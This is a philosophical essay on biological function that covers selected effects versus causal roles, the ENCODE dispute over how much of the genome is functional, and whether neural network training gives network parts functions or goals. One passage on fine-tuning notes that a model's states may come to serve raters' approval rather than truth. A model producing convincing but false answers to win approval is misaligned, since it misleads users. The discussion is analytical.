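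Garson finds two arguments for the between-discipline view. The first is that biologists in many fields assign functions without mentioning selection. The second is that some assign functions to things with no history of natural selection, as ecologists do with types of soil.

Garson replies that people can rely on an idea without mentioning it. Scientists often say that one event caused another without discussing what would have happened otherwise, even though this is part of what they mean according to a leading theory of causation. Neander makes a similar point about physiology. No two bodies are exactly alike, so physiologists generalise by describing a body in which every part functions normally. She thinks selection best explains this use of "normally".

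He mainly objects that both arguments address only natural selection among organisms. On his generalized theory, selection within a single lifetime also creates functions, and this happens in many of the fields that are supposed to use only causal roles. His example from neuroscience is the cat's visual cortex, where most cells in one layer respond to both eyes. Experiments in the 1960s showed that if a kitten is blind in one eye from birth, within a few weeks most of these cells respond only to the working eye.

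Kittens raised in complete darkness for their first months keep as many cells that respond to both eyes as normal kittens do, although none of their connections carry visual signals. Disuse alone therefore does not eliminate connections. The connections from the blind eye disappear because the more active ones from the working eye displace them. Garson concludes that a surviving connection has the function of passing on visual information, because doing so explains why it is still there. A neuroscientist can give this explanation without mentioning evolution.

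On the pluralist view, a listener has to work out what "function" means from the question at issue. Garson holds that biologists are committed to the selected-effects sense if they use the word both to explain why something exists and to allow for malfunction, and to the causal-role sense otherwise. He admits that many cases will be ambiguous.

Davini points out that Garson argues mostly against the between-discipline view, so Davini offers a positive argument for the alternative. Physiologists often call a system dysfunctional, for example when it can no longer keep body temperature steady. Since Cummins's definition does not allow for malfunction, Davini concludes that physiologists need selected effects as well as causal roles.

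This argument works against Cummins's own definition, but not against Godfrey-Smith's version of the causal-role account or Boorse's theory, both of which allow for malfunction. The kitten case is better evidence for Garson because the question there is explicitly why a connection exists.

### The reply from ecology

In *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard (2025) argue that even Garson's broader theory does not fit ecology. Ecologists use "role function" for what a species or non-living thing contributes to an ecosystem process, such as pollination or nutrient cycling.

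One difficulty is that Garson requires selection to take place in a population whose members affect each other's use of a common resource. Ecosystems have no sharp borders, and when one replaces another, the change may happen species by species, without the two competing as wholes. Dussault and Bouchard allow that parts of a large ecosystem might sometimes compete for space, but they know of no good examples.

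They think the more basic problem is that ecologists use role functions to explain how an ecosystem keeps working, not why it contains a particular species. Many trees in Samoa depend on flying foxes, pigeons and doves to spread their seeds. After cyclones and fires damaged the forests in the early 1990s, one species of flying fox declined by about 90% and another by less than 10%. Animals that had previously spread fewer of the seeds took over, and the seeds continued to spread.

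Ecologists call a species "functionally dormant" if it contributes little now but would contribute more under other conditions. If a species has always been dormant, its past contributions cannot explain why it is there, so it has no function on Garson's theory. But an ecologist predicting whether a forest will recover from the next storm has to take that species into account. Similarly, lightning accounts for about 5 to 8% of nitrogen fixation, which turns nitrogen from the air into forms that plants can use, but it does not strike *because* it helps ecosystems.

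Dussault and Bouchard propose defining an item's role function by whether its presence makes the ecosystem more likely to persist, which is close to Bigelow and Pargetter's theory. They conclude that between-discipline pluralism still holds for ecology, and add that it would also hold if Cummins's account fitted the field better than theirs. They also warn that Garson's theory could be correct but unimportant if many other fields resemble ecology.

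Garson can accept ecology as an exception, since he never claimed that every use of "function" refers to selection. But the objection also exposes a gap in his argument about other fields. Even if a selection process occurs in the brain, neuroscientists who speak of functions may not usually be referring to selection. Someone who traces a signal through a kitten's cortex may want to know only how the kitten sees. Settling how common each use is would require examining a large sample of papers from each field.

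### Two concepts in one explanation

Both of Garson's forms of pluralism assign the two concepts of function to separate research problems. Cusimano and Sterner argue that some problems need both at once. They call their view integrative pluralism, a term from the philosopher Sandra Mitchell, who studied how biologists explain the division of labour in insect colonies. Biologists combine models of genes, individuals and whole colonies, although the models' assumptions conflict and no single theory covers them all.

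Their own example is the evolution of proteins, which often starts when a copying error leaves an organism with two copies of a gene. On what biologists call the gene-sharing model, a new division of labour arises as follows:

1. A gene's protein does two jobs, and past selection favoured it for both.
2. Because of the protein's chemistry, any change that improves one job makes the other worse.
3. A copying error duplicates the gene.
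4. One copy can now become better at one job while the other copy keeps doing the other.
5. This benefits the organism, so selection spreads the duplication, and each copy ends up specialised.

The protein's two original functions are selected effects. The conflict between them depends on the causal roles of amino acids, the protein's building blocks. Without these causal roles, the model could not explain how the selected functions changed. The duplication also has what Cusimano and Sterner call a propensity function, its present contribution to survival and reproduction.

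In a rival model, the spare copy is useless at first and collects harmless mutations, until the environment changes and one of them becomes useful. Biologists disagree about which models matter most, but this one also combines the three concepts.

The example refutes the claim that each research problem needs only one concept of function, but it is compatible with Godfrey-Smith's claim that the concepts are distinct. In the gene-sharing model, the selected functions belong to copies of the gene, the causal roles to amino acids, and the propensity function to the duplication. Ascribing each kind of function means something different, and the explanation would fail if a biologist confused them.

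Cusimano and Sterner disagree with him about the word. They think there is good reason to keep "function" for all of these concepts, because if they replaced it, biologists would have to learn and enforce new terms, and a shared word may help them combine the concepts. Biologists can still say "evolutionary function" or "role function" when they need to be precise.

### The charge that pluralism is only pragmatism

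In 1992 the philosopher Adrian Cussins argued that pluralism conflicts with naturalism, the view that everything belongs to one natural world. If chairs consist of molecules, an explanation of chairs cannot be wholly independent of an explanation of molecules. In *Pluralism, Pragmatism and Functional Explanations*, Shaw (2016) replies that pluralists about function do not need independent explanations. They can hold that keeping both concepts serves science better than attempts to merge them have.

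One of Shaw's examples is Beth Preston's criticism of Millikan. Sea turtles have flippers because flippers helped their ancestors swim, but the turtles also came to dig with them. Millikan extended her theory to count such new uses as derived functions. Preston objected that this weakens the theory, which was meant to distinguish what a trait is supposed to do from whatever an animal happens to use it for.

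Shaw defends pluralism about function on pragmatic grounds. He concludes that it is justified as long as it helps scientists, and that a future theory might unite the two concepts without losing anything. A critic could object that if usefulness is the only reason for having two concepts, pluralism seems to describe biologists' habits rather than functions themselves.

The complaint is partly right. Biologists can settle whether to call both things "functions" by considering what is useful. But usefulness has no bearing on whether ancestral animals left more offspring because their hearts pumped blood, or whether a living animal's circulation depends on its heart. These are separate facts, and one can hold without the other, as in the Middle Eastern flies. A future theory might describe both with a single concept, but biologists would still need separate evidence for each.

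### Four conditions for keeping both concepts

None of these philosophers lists the conditions under which biologists can safely use two concepts of function. Their arguments suggest four, which one could also apply to trained networks:

1. The two concepts answer different questions.
2. Speakers can say which concept they mean.
3. An inference from one concept to the other needs its own evidence.
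4. No practical decision requires a single verdict where the two concepts disagree.

If both concepts answered the same question but gave different answers, at least one answer would be wrong. The two claims about the tumour DNA are compatible because they answer different questions. The claim that the DNA is for limiting cell division is about its evolutionary past, and the claim that it drives cell division is about how the tumour grows. A larger question may include both smaller ones, as the question about duplicated genes does.

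Biologists can meet the second condition without specifying their meaning every time. A claim about myelin can stay ambiguous when the difference doesn't matter, as long as the speaker could clarify it if asked. Ambiguity matters more when people compare or add up claims, and this kind of confusion was one of the charges in the dispute over how much of the human genome has a function.

The third condition allows one kind of function to be evidence for the other. Walsh and Ariew claimed that biologists discover evolutionary functions by analysing causal roles. Cusimano and Sterner reply that biologists can also detect past selection by comparing protein sequences, without knowing what the amino acids do. Conversely, biologists can use rates of change in related proteins to predict the causal roles of amino acids. Each inference depends on assumptions that may be false. For example, someone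 who saw only that the Middle Eastern flies benefit from their metabolism might conclude that selection had favoured it for adjusting their size, but the flies around Puerto Rico are a reason to doubt this.

A practical decision can create a conflict even when the other three conditions hold. Suppose a conservation agency may protect only species that have a function in a forest. A species that has always been dormant has a role in the forest's ability to recover from storms, but no function on Garson's theory, and the agency must decide whether to protect it. If the rule is meant to help the forest recover, officials can use the ecologists' concept and the conflict disappears. If the rule has no clear purpose, pluralism gives them no reason to prefer one answer, because both are correct.

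## The dispute over how much of the human genome has a function

In 2012 researchers on a large project reported that they had assigned functions to 80.4% of the human genome. Most estimates based on natural selection are below 15%. The researchers had counted DNA that does something, while the lower estimates include only DNA that selection preserves.

The human genome has about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. Just over 1% of them specify proteins, and some of the rest control when cells use their genes. In 1972 the geneticist Susumu Ohno promoted the term "junk DNA" for DNA that does nothing for the organism. He pointed out that lungfish and salamanders can have 36 times as much DNA as humans, though surely not 36 times as many genes.

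### What ENCODE counted

The project, called ENCODE (short for Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), aims to map every functional element in the genome. The ENCODE Project Consortium (2012), in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*, defined a functional element as a stretch of DNA that encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or that shows "a reproducible biochemical signature". The consortium combined 1,640 sets of data from 147 types of cell. The main activities it counted were:

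| Activity | How researchers detected it | Share of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA | Sequencing the RNA in cells | 62% |
| Chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around | Antibodies that pick out marked histones | 56.1% |
| Loose packing, which lets other proteins reach the DNA | Mainly an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA | 15.2% |
| Binding by transcription factors, proteins that help turn genes on or off | Antibodies that pick out these proteins | 8.1% |

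These shares overlap, so they do not add up to the total. In total, 80.4% of bases showed at least one of the activities in at least one cell type. Leaving out RNA and the broad histone marks reduces this to 44.2%. The consortium's strictest count, which includes only the short sequences where proteins seem to touch the DNA, gives 8.5%. The consortium considered all these figures too low because it had not tested every cell type.

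The totals also depend on how precisely a method locates an activity. Many of ENCODE's methods pick out regions of several hundred bases, although a transcription factor typically binds to only 6 to 15. Counting a 300-base region because it contains a 10-base binding site adds thirty times as much to the total as counting the site alone.

### Estimating the share under selection

Mutations occur throughout the genome, but those that damage useful DNA tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Useful DNA therefore changes more slowly than useless DNA. To find it, researchers line up matching stretches from several species and count the differences. They compare this count with the count for DNA they assume has no function, often the remains of transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. If this reference DNA differs between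 two species at 40 bases in every 100, and another stretch differs at only 10, selection has probably preserved that stretch.

Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, collect several estimates of this kind, and Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, add more recent ones:

| Method | Share under selection |
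|---|---|
| Early comparisons with the mouse | About 5% |
| Comparing insertions and deletions across species (2006) | 2.56–3.25% |
| A revised version of the same model (2014) | 8.2% |
| Adding allowances for fast-changing functional DNA (2007) | 20% |
| Comparing 240 mammals (2023) | 10.7% |
| Comparing living people, noncoding DNA only (2025) | 7.7–9.2% |

The 20% figure is an outlier, partly because it starts from the loosest of three earlier estimates. The figure for 240 mammals is uncertain, since *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, a companion to that study, reports about 13%.

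Di and colleagues produced the 2025 estimate by studying differences among living people. Harmful mutations usually stay rare, so an excess of rare variants is a sign of selection. The team looked at noncoding DNA with some biochemical sign of activity, which makes up 53% of the genome, and estimated that about 17% of new mutations there are harmful. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, or 7.7% after a correction for bias in the method. Most of these mutations are only slightly harmful.

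This estimate is close to some older estimates, but it does not cover the same DNA. The 5% of sites that have changed least among primates contain only about 17% of the harmful noncoding mutations. A comparison between species can therefore give roughly the right total and still miss much of the DNA that matters in humans.

A different approach starts from mutational load, the burden that harmful mutations place on a population. Suppose each child has 60 new mutations, and a quarter of those that fall in functional DNA are harmful. If 5% of the genome is functional, a child has on average 60 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.75 new harmful mutations, and about 47% of children have none (e^−0.75). If 80% is functional, the average is 12, and only about six children in a million have none (e^−12). It seems couples would then need to have an impossible number of children to stop harmful mutations from building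 up. Dan Graur used an argument of this kind in 2017 to conclude that at most 25% of the genome can be functional.

This limit is stricter when the mutations are more harmful. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, calculate how much people would differ in fitness once selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise. The logarithm of fitness then has a variance of *n* × *u* × *s*, where *n* is the number of functional sites, *u* is the rate of harmful mutation per site and *s* is the proportion by which each mutation reduces fitness. In the example with 80% functional DNA, *n* × *u* is 6. A person two standard deviations above the average would then have nearly five times the average number of children if each mutation reduces fitness by a tenth, but only about 17% more than average if each reduces it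 by a thousandth. Mutational load is therefore weaker evidence against a large functional share if most harmful mutations reduce fitness very little.

### The charge that ENCODE mistook activity for function

Much of the publicity in 2012 presented ENCODE's result as the end of junk DNA. A news article in *Science* announced a "eulogy" for junk DNA, and the editors of *The Lancet* wrote that the DNA between genes is full of elements that control genes.

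Doolittle and Brunet find two mistakes in this. The first is a logical error that Graur and colleagues had already pointed out in 2013. Working genes are transcribed, but it does not follow that all transcribed DNA does useful work.

Palazzo and Lee (2015), in *Non-coding RNA*, argue that cells do pointless things all the time, which makes that inference less safe. The enzyme that transcribes DNA tends to start at genes, but it occasionally starts on almost any DNA it can reach. Cells quickly destroy most of the stray RNA that results. By ENCODE's own estimates, a typical human cell line has fewer than 1,000 kinds of long noncoding RNA at more than one copy per cell. Selection cannot remove every source of stray RNA because it barely affects mutations that do little harm, especially in a species whose breeding population has been small for most of its history. Palazzo and Lee therefore recommend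 assuming that an RNA molecule is junk until there is evidence that it has a function. They accept, however, that scarcity alone does not show that an RNA molecule is junk, because one that acts right where the cell makes it may need only a few copies.

The second mistake concerns the meaning of "function". In Huntington's disease, a three-base sequence repeats too many times within a gene. The repeats play a causal role in the disease, but selection did not favour them for causing it. Doolittle and Brunet argue that calling DNA junk was always a claim about selected effects, namely that most of the genome is not there because of anything it does for the organism. Evidence that this DNA is active does not contradict that claim.

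Transposable elements make up about half of the human genome. Many of them are in the genome because they were good at copying themselves, and some must be transcribed to do so. Selection among the elements may have favoured this transcription, but that does not make it useful to people, just as flies do not benefit when the segregation distorter gene disables sperm. A few elements now help control human genes. Doolittle and Brunet argue that selection cannot have kept the rest for uses that some of them might have later.

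They also argue that an ENCODE-style survey of the lungfish would probably show activity in most of its DNA too. If activity were enough for function, the lungfish would have about 36 times as much functional DNA as a human. Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, reply that some species have large genomes because they carry extra copies of the whole set of chromosomes. This may explain how some genomes grew, but it does not show that the extra DNA is useful.

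### What can be said for ENCODE

In a later clarification, Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome*, who were members of ENCODE, accepted part of the criticism. They distinguished three kinds of evidence:

- **Biochemical evidence** shows that a stretch of DNA is active.
- **Evolutionary evidence** shows that selection has preserved it.
- **Genetic evidence** shows that changing it affects the cell or organism.

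They wrote that biochemical signatures are not "definitive proof of function on their own", and that ENCODE's maps matter far more than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues complained in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology* (2014) that this still avoided the question of what function is. The complaint is fair, because researchers cannot decide how to combine the three kinds of evidence until they define function.

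Kellis and colleagues are right, however, that a lack of conservation does not prove a lack of function. Comparing species cannot reveal DNA that became important only in humans. Different sequences can also have the same function, so a sequence may change without losing its function. *High Rate of Mutation and Efficient Removal by Selection of Structural Variants*, a 2026 study of roundworms, found that selection removes most large insertions and deletions, even those between genes. Some DNA may therefore tolerate changes to single bases but not to its length, and methods that count only single-base changes would miss it.

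Mattick and Dinger add that the usual method is circular, because it uses the remains of transposable elements as reference DNA and assumes that they have no function. If some of this DNA were functional, it would have changed more slowly than useless DNA, and researchers would underestimate selection elsewhere. This is a weakness, but Kellis and colleagues report that methods that use other reference DNA, or allow for functional DNA that changes quickly, give estimates of about 12 to 15%, still far below 80%.

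The best argument for ENCODE's approach comes from stretches of DNA whose roles biologists have worked out. Before birth, humans make a fetal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. One stretch near the fetal genes increases gene activity in laboratory tests, yet shows almost no sign of conservation across mammals. A protein called BCL11A attaches to another site nearby and helps to switch the fetal genes off in adults. This site is not conserved across mammals either, at least partly because only primates switch the genes off in this way. To explain why adults stop making fetal haemoglobin, biologists need to know what this site does, whether or not anyone can show that selection favoured it.

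This is a causal role in Cummins's sense, but most of ENCODE's 80.4% does not meet that standard. The transcription factor GATA1, for example, binds to many places in the genome where it has no detectable effect. The 80.4% is better understood as the share of the genome where researchers might look for causal roles. No one has measured how much DNA has such a role, and the answer would depend on which capacities one wanted to explain. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* comes closer. It uses both conservation and biochemical activity to estimate where changes to the DNA would have consequences, and puts the share at 33.3%.

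ENCODE's later publications are more careful. *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* counts biochemical activities only if they have "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", and *Perspectives on ENCODE* calls the sites the project maps "candidate" regulatory elements.

### Two answers that do not conflict

A function pluralist can accept that most of the genome is active in some cell and that selection preserves only a small part of it. Doolittle (2018) says in *We simply cannot go on being so vague about 'function'* that there may be no right or wrong choice between the two concepts of function. The error was to use results about one to "refute" a claim about the other. People drew a conclusion about selected effects without the separate evidence that pluralism requires. The reverse inference would be just as bad, since the lack of conservation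 at the BCL11A site does not show that the site has no role in blood cells.

Separating the concepts still leaves some questions about selected effects open. Doolittle and Brunet give the example of chaperones, proteins that help other proteins keep their shape. Once a cell has a chaperone, its other proteins can pick up mutations that would otherwise have made them unstable. They then depend on the chaperone, and selection removes any mutation that disables it, even though selection never favoured the chaperone for helping those proteins. Doolittle and Brunet are unsure whether this help is a function. On Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory it probably is, because it explains why selection has recently kept the chaperone. A method that looks for conserved DNA would count the chaperone's gene in either case, so on some versions of the account, the share of the genome under selection is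 not exactly the share with selected effects.

### Proposals for separate words

Doolittle and colleagues suggested in 2014 that biologists should keep "function" for selected effects and otherwise speak of an "effect", "activity" or "role". Under this rule, the 2012 claim would have been that "80.4% of the genome shows biochemical activity", which readers would have been much less likely to mistake for a refutation of junk DNA. But the rule would also stop researchers from saying that the BCL11A site has a function until they had evidence of selection. By 2018 Doolittle saw a good case for dropping "function" altogether and saying either what a thing does or why it is there. That proposal treats both concepts equally, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that biologists would give up the word.

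Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, keep "function" for selected effects and divide the genome into four kinds of DNA:

| Name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Literal DNA | Selection preserves the order of the bases |
| Indifferent DNA | Selection preserves the presence of the DNA but not its exact sequence |
| Junk DNA | The DNA neither helps nor harms the organism |
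| Garbage DNA | The DNA harms the organism, but selection has not yet removed it |

This scheme is useful because it separates a lack of conserved sequence from a lack of function. For example, a spacer whose length matters is indifferent DNA, not junk. But the names refer only to selection, so researchers would still need another word, such as "role", for what a piece of junk DNA does in a disease.

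New terms also don't settle how much of a molecule to count as functional. Doolittle considers a long RNA molecule in which selection preserves only a short region at one end. Even if researchers could delete most of the rest without harm, they would still have to decide whether to count the whole molecule or only that region.

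## The view that training gives networks functions

Every trained neural network has a training history, even though nobody designs its units individually. If that history is of the right kind, an etiological account can assign functions to the network's parts, just as it does to hearts.

### Whether training is selection

Natural selection acts on a population of rivals, but gradient descent adjusts a single network. Suppose a network has one weight *w*, currently 1, and its loss is (*w* − 3)². The slope of the loss at that point is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4, so with a step size of 0.1 the new weight is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The computer calculated which direction would reduce the loss and moved the weight that way. No rival network with a weight of 0.6 did worse and died out. Buller's strong theory requires inheritance and rival variants, so on that theory this process could not give the weight a function.

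In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is similar enough to evolution to give networks functions. Traits that increase fitness tend to persist, and in their view weight configurations that reduce prediction error are also more likely to persist. They acknowledge an important difference, since mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They do not think this affects their argument, because both processes optimise something and so provide a standard of success.

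They seem right that variants need not arise randomly, since the selected-effects account does not require variants to come from any particular source. But it is less clear what persists through training. An update can change every weight slightly, so an exact configuration may not last beyond a single step. Something coarser can last, such as a group of units that responds to a certain pattern, and the question is whether it lasts because of what it does.

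The arithmetic of gradient descent suggests that it often does. For a weight that connects unit A to unit B,

slope of the loss = (A's output) × (rate at which the loss changes with B's total input)

If unit A's output is zero on a training example, that example does not change the weight of A's connection to unit B. If A is active and pushes B in a direction that lowers the loss, the update strengthens the connection. A unit's connections can therefore be strong because of what the unit contributed on earlier examples. This has the form of an etiological explanation, even though the network was not selected over competing networks.

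Rivals may also exist within the training process. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, and because probabilities add up to 1, one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Garson's revised theory requires rivals to affect each other's prospects by using a common resource, and the fixed total of probability arguably counts as one. If so, the network's dispositions to produce certain outputs have functions, but this does little to settle whether a group of units deep inside the network has one.

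For the units, a better candidate is what Garson calls differential retention. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. At first the network memorised its examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it had a general method, which in effect places the numbers on a circle and adds by moving around it. The memorised answers then disappeared while the general method remained, much as the active connections in a kitten's visual cortex displace those from a blind eye. A defender of Garson's theory would still have to say what common resource the two mechanisms were using.

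Nicholas Shea's account of function does not need rivals. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Shea recognises three processes that can stabilise a disposition: natural selection, a contribution to the persistence of a single organism, and learning from feedback. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this idea to machine learning and matches the parts of the two processes roughly as follows:

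| | Natural selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | A population | A network |
| What persists or disappears | Traits of organisms | Combinations of weights, dispositions to behave |
| Input | The environment that a generation faces | The data or situation that the network receives |
| Output | The effects of the traits | The network's answers or actions |
| Feedback | Numbers of offspring | Loss or reward |

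Butlin admits that the analogy is imperfect, but includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that reliably bring about outcomes. Boorse's broken gas hose stays broken because of its effects, but it isn't part of such a system. Butlin adds that learning methods themselves have functions, because evolution or engineers produced them. Similarly, Millikan holds that antibodies get their function from the mechanism that makes them. In a network, however, engineers chose the mechanism, so part of the standard may come from their intentions.

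The strictest versions of the selected-effects account do not cover training, because training is not natural selection. But Garson and Shea broadened the account to cover learning in brains. Anyone who accepts that learning gives the connections in a kitten's brain their functions has little reason to deny that training can do the same for the connections in a neural network.

### What a language model's states are for

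Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a weight configuration has its function because of its role in reducing the loss. Taken alone, this is too general, because it would give every part of a network the same function, as if the function of every organ were reproduction. A useful account has to specify how each part helped reduce the loss.

Philosophers writing about language models mostly want to know whether any part of a model has a function that involves the world outside text. If functions settle what internal states represent, as teleosemantics holds, a state that appears when a model processes the word "Paris" might be about the city or only about the word, depending on its function. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes a language model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next word or word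 fragment, and the model succeeds or fails at this purely within language. The ultimate functions are broader things the model achieves by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately.

On this view, the clearest source of ultimate functions is fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the grader is a second network trained on people's rankings of answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. If honest answers score better, the updates favour internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. They can have this function even if the model is not very accurate, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs although most never do. When the model confidently names the wrong capital of a country, the states involved have failed to perform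 their function.

But the rankings depend directly on what people believe and only indirectly on what is true, so a false but convincing answer ranks as high as a true one. As with the frog, two properties usually occurred together during training, in this case truth and raters' approval, and either could describe what the states are for. Following Neander, one might say that they are for producing answers that raters approve of, because the grader responds to approval. They might instead be for tracking the truth, following Millikan, provided that truth explains why approval was worth pursuing. Coelho Mollo and Millière show that fine-tuning can give a model functions beyond predicting text, but both of these functions go beyond predicting text, so their argument does not establish which one the states have.

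They argue, more controversially, that in pretraining a model can predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation described than by memorising sentences, because there are far more descriptions than situations. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly argue that representing the world could be a means to predicting words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word of a physics textbook.

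The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without any description of the rules or the board. The researchers trained a probe, a separate small program, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. A probe can find information that a model does not use, so researchers also edited the activity. When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these internal states have the function of carrying information about the board.

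The editing experiment shows what the states do in the finished model, but it does not directly show that training strengthened them because of that effect. This is a reasonable inference when the states improve predictions and gradient descent strengthens whatever improves predictions. Measuring the states at several points during training would give more direct evidence. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the argument to work only in limited domains, because games have strict rules and most text does not.

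Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* also applies Millikan's theory, but concludes more modestly that an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network, describes the contexts in which that word appears. The two conclusions concern different systems, so both may be true. Othello-GPT performs better if it keeps track of the board, whereas an algorithm whose task depends only on which words occur together would gain nothing by representing the city of Paris.

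Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from its prompt. Given a prompt with a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes, a large model can often supply the code for a new colour. Its weights do not change, but some research suggests that a network can carry out something like gradient descent while it processes the examples. The philosopher Lotem Elber-Dorozko warns against assuming that every function a system performs has its own optimising process. A model may be able to rewrite a tenancy agreement as a limerick even if no process, in training or in the prompt, favoured that task. It may be combining abilities that training favoured for other reasons. Showing that a task has its own selection history requires evidence of a process that responded to success at that task.

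### A network with no training history

Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt the Swampman case to language models. They imagine an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. The two models would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would have no functions and represent nothing, because no process had favoured them for anything. On their view, even brief fine-tuning would begin to give those states functions.

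In a second version, the lucky model goes through pretraining only, yet ends up with the same weights as a model that also went through fine-tuning. The lucky model would have whatever functions pretraining can establish but none from fine-tuning, so two networks with identical weights could have different functions. Ordinary copies of a model's weights do not differ in this way, because they inherit the training history of the original.

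Such coincidences are too unlikely to matter in practice, but they show how much the account depends on history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues for an alternative to the approach that Butlin, Goldstein and Levinstein, and Coelho Mollo and Millière share. Someone who wants to know what a model's states represent might well expect to find out by examining the model. Defenders of the etiological account can reply that examining the model shows what it does, but not which of its answers count as mistakes.

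### Functions without goals

A network may have functions without having goals. Butlin begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. On this theory, a system acts when an internal state that correlates with something in its surroundings causes its behaviour, and the system learned that behaviour partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition.

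AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's condition for agency. During training, it assigned a probability to each of 1,000 categories for each image. The training program then compared these probabilities with the correct label and adjusted the network's weights. Some pattern of activity came to correlate with images of pandas and to cause the output "panda". Dretske's theory therefore seems to make AlexNet an agent, which Butlin finds implausible. AlexNet has the function of classifying images, as a heart has the function of pumping blood, but neither pursues a goal.

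Butlin contrasts it with DQN, a reinforcement learning system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games at a human level. DQN received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score. Nobody told it which move was correct, and a move that earned nothing at once could still be necessary for earning points later. To deal with this, DQN estimated the value of each move, meaning the total future reward to expect after making it. After each move, it corrected the estimate in proportion to this error:

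error = reward + γ × (value of the best next move) − (old value of this move)

Here γ (gamma) is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a character must climb a ladder, which earns nothing, to reach a coin worth 10 points. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error. The first time the character takes the coin, the error is 10, so the estimated value of taking it rises to 5. The next time the character climbs the ladder, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimated value of climbing rises to 2.25. DQN learns to climb the ladder because climbing leads to the coin.

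On Butlin's account, a system has goals because its outputs affect its later inputs and its learning process is sensitive to that effect. DQN meets both conditions. AlexNet's answer about one image had no influence on which image came next, so AlexNet could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow. Unlike functions, which belong to features of a system, goals belong to the whole system, because the whole system interacts with its environment over many steps.

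On Butlin's account, goals depend on history, just as functions do. A system keeps its goals after engineers stop training it, because learning still explains its outputs. Engineers could also record DQN's moves and use supervised learning, the method used for AlexNet, to train a second network to copy them. The copy would have no goals on Butlin's account, even if it played exactly as DQN did. A good enough copy would still be goal-directed in the sense that Nagel discussed, because it would reach the coin from many starting points and recover from disturbances. Anyone who only wanted to predict how the two networks would play could ignore Butlin's distinction between them.

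Butlin concludes that a language model with only pretraining has no goals, because its guess at the next word during pretraining does not change the text it sees next. The case is different when a grader scores whole answers, since each word the model writes becomes part of its input for the next. It is clearer still when a model learns to use a computer, because its commands change the files and messages it later receives. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million task attempts in four weeks of reinforcement learning for a single model, built for coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks. By Butlin's criterion, such training gives a language model goals as well as functions, but the criterion specifies only that those goals concern whatever the reward measured.

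### The Price equation

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer 2026) describes training with the Price equation, which George Price introduced into evolutionary biology in 1970. Biologists use the equation to calculate how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next. Soubki and colleagues treat a network's possible outputs as the population.

Give each output *o* a trait score *s*, such as 1 if it is polite and 0 if it is not. If *p* is the probability of an output before a training step, the average level of the trait is

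*T* = sum of *p* × *s* over all outputs

Let *p*′ be the probability after the step, and let ω (omega) be the ratio *p*′/*p*, so that an output with an ω of 2 has become twice as likely. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ω, weighted by the old probabilities, must also be 1. If the trait scores stay the same, the derivation takes three lines:

1. new *T* = sum of *p*′ × *s* = sum of *p* × ω × *s* = average of (ω × *s*)
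2. change in *T* = average of (ω × *s*) − average of *s*
3. Because the average of ω is 1, change in *T* = average of (ω × *s*) − (average of ω) × (average of *s*)

The last expression is the covariance of ω and *s*, which is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. A trait therefore becomes more common when the outputs that have it tend to gain probability.

Suppose that a network has four equally likely outputs, the first two of which are polite:

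| Output | Trait score | Old probability | New probability | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

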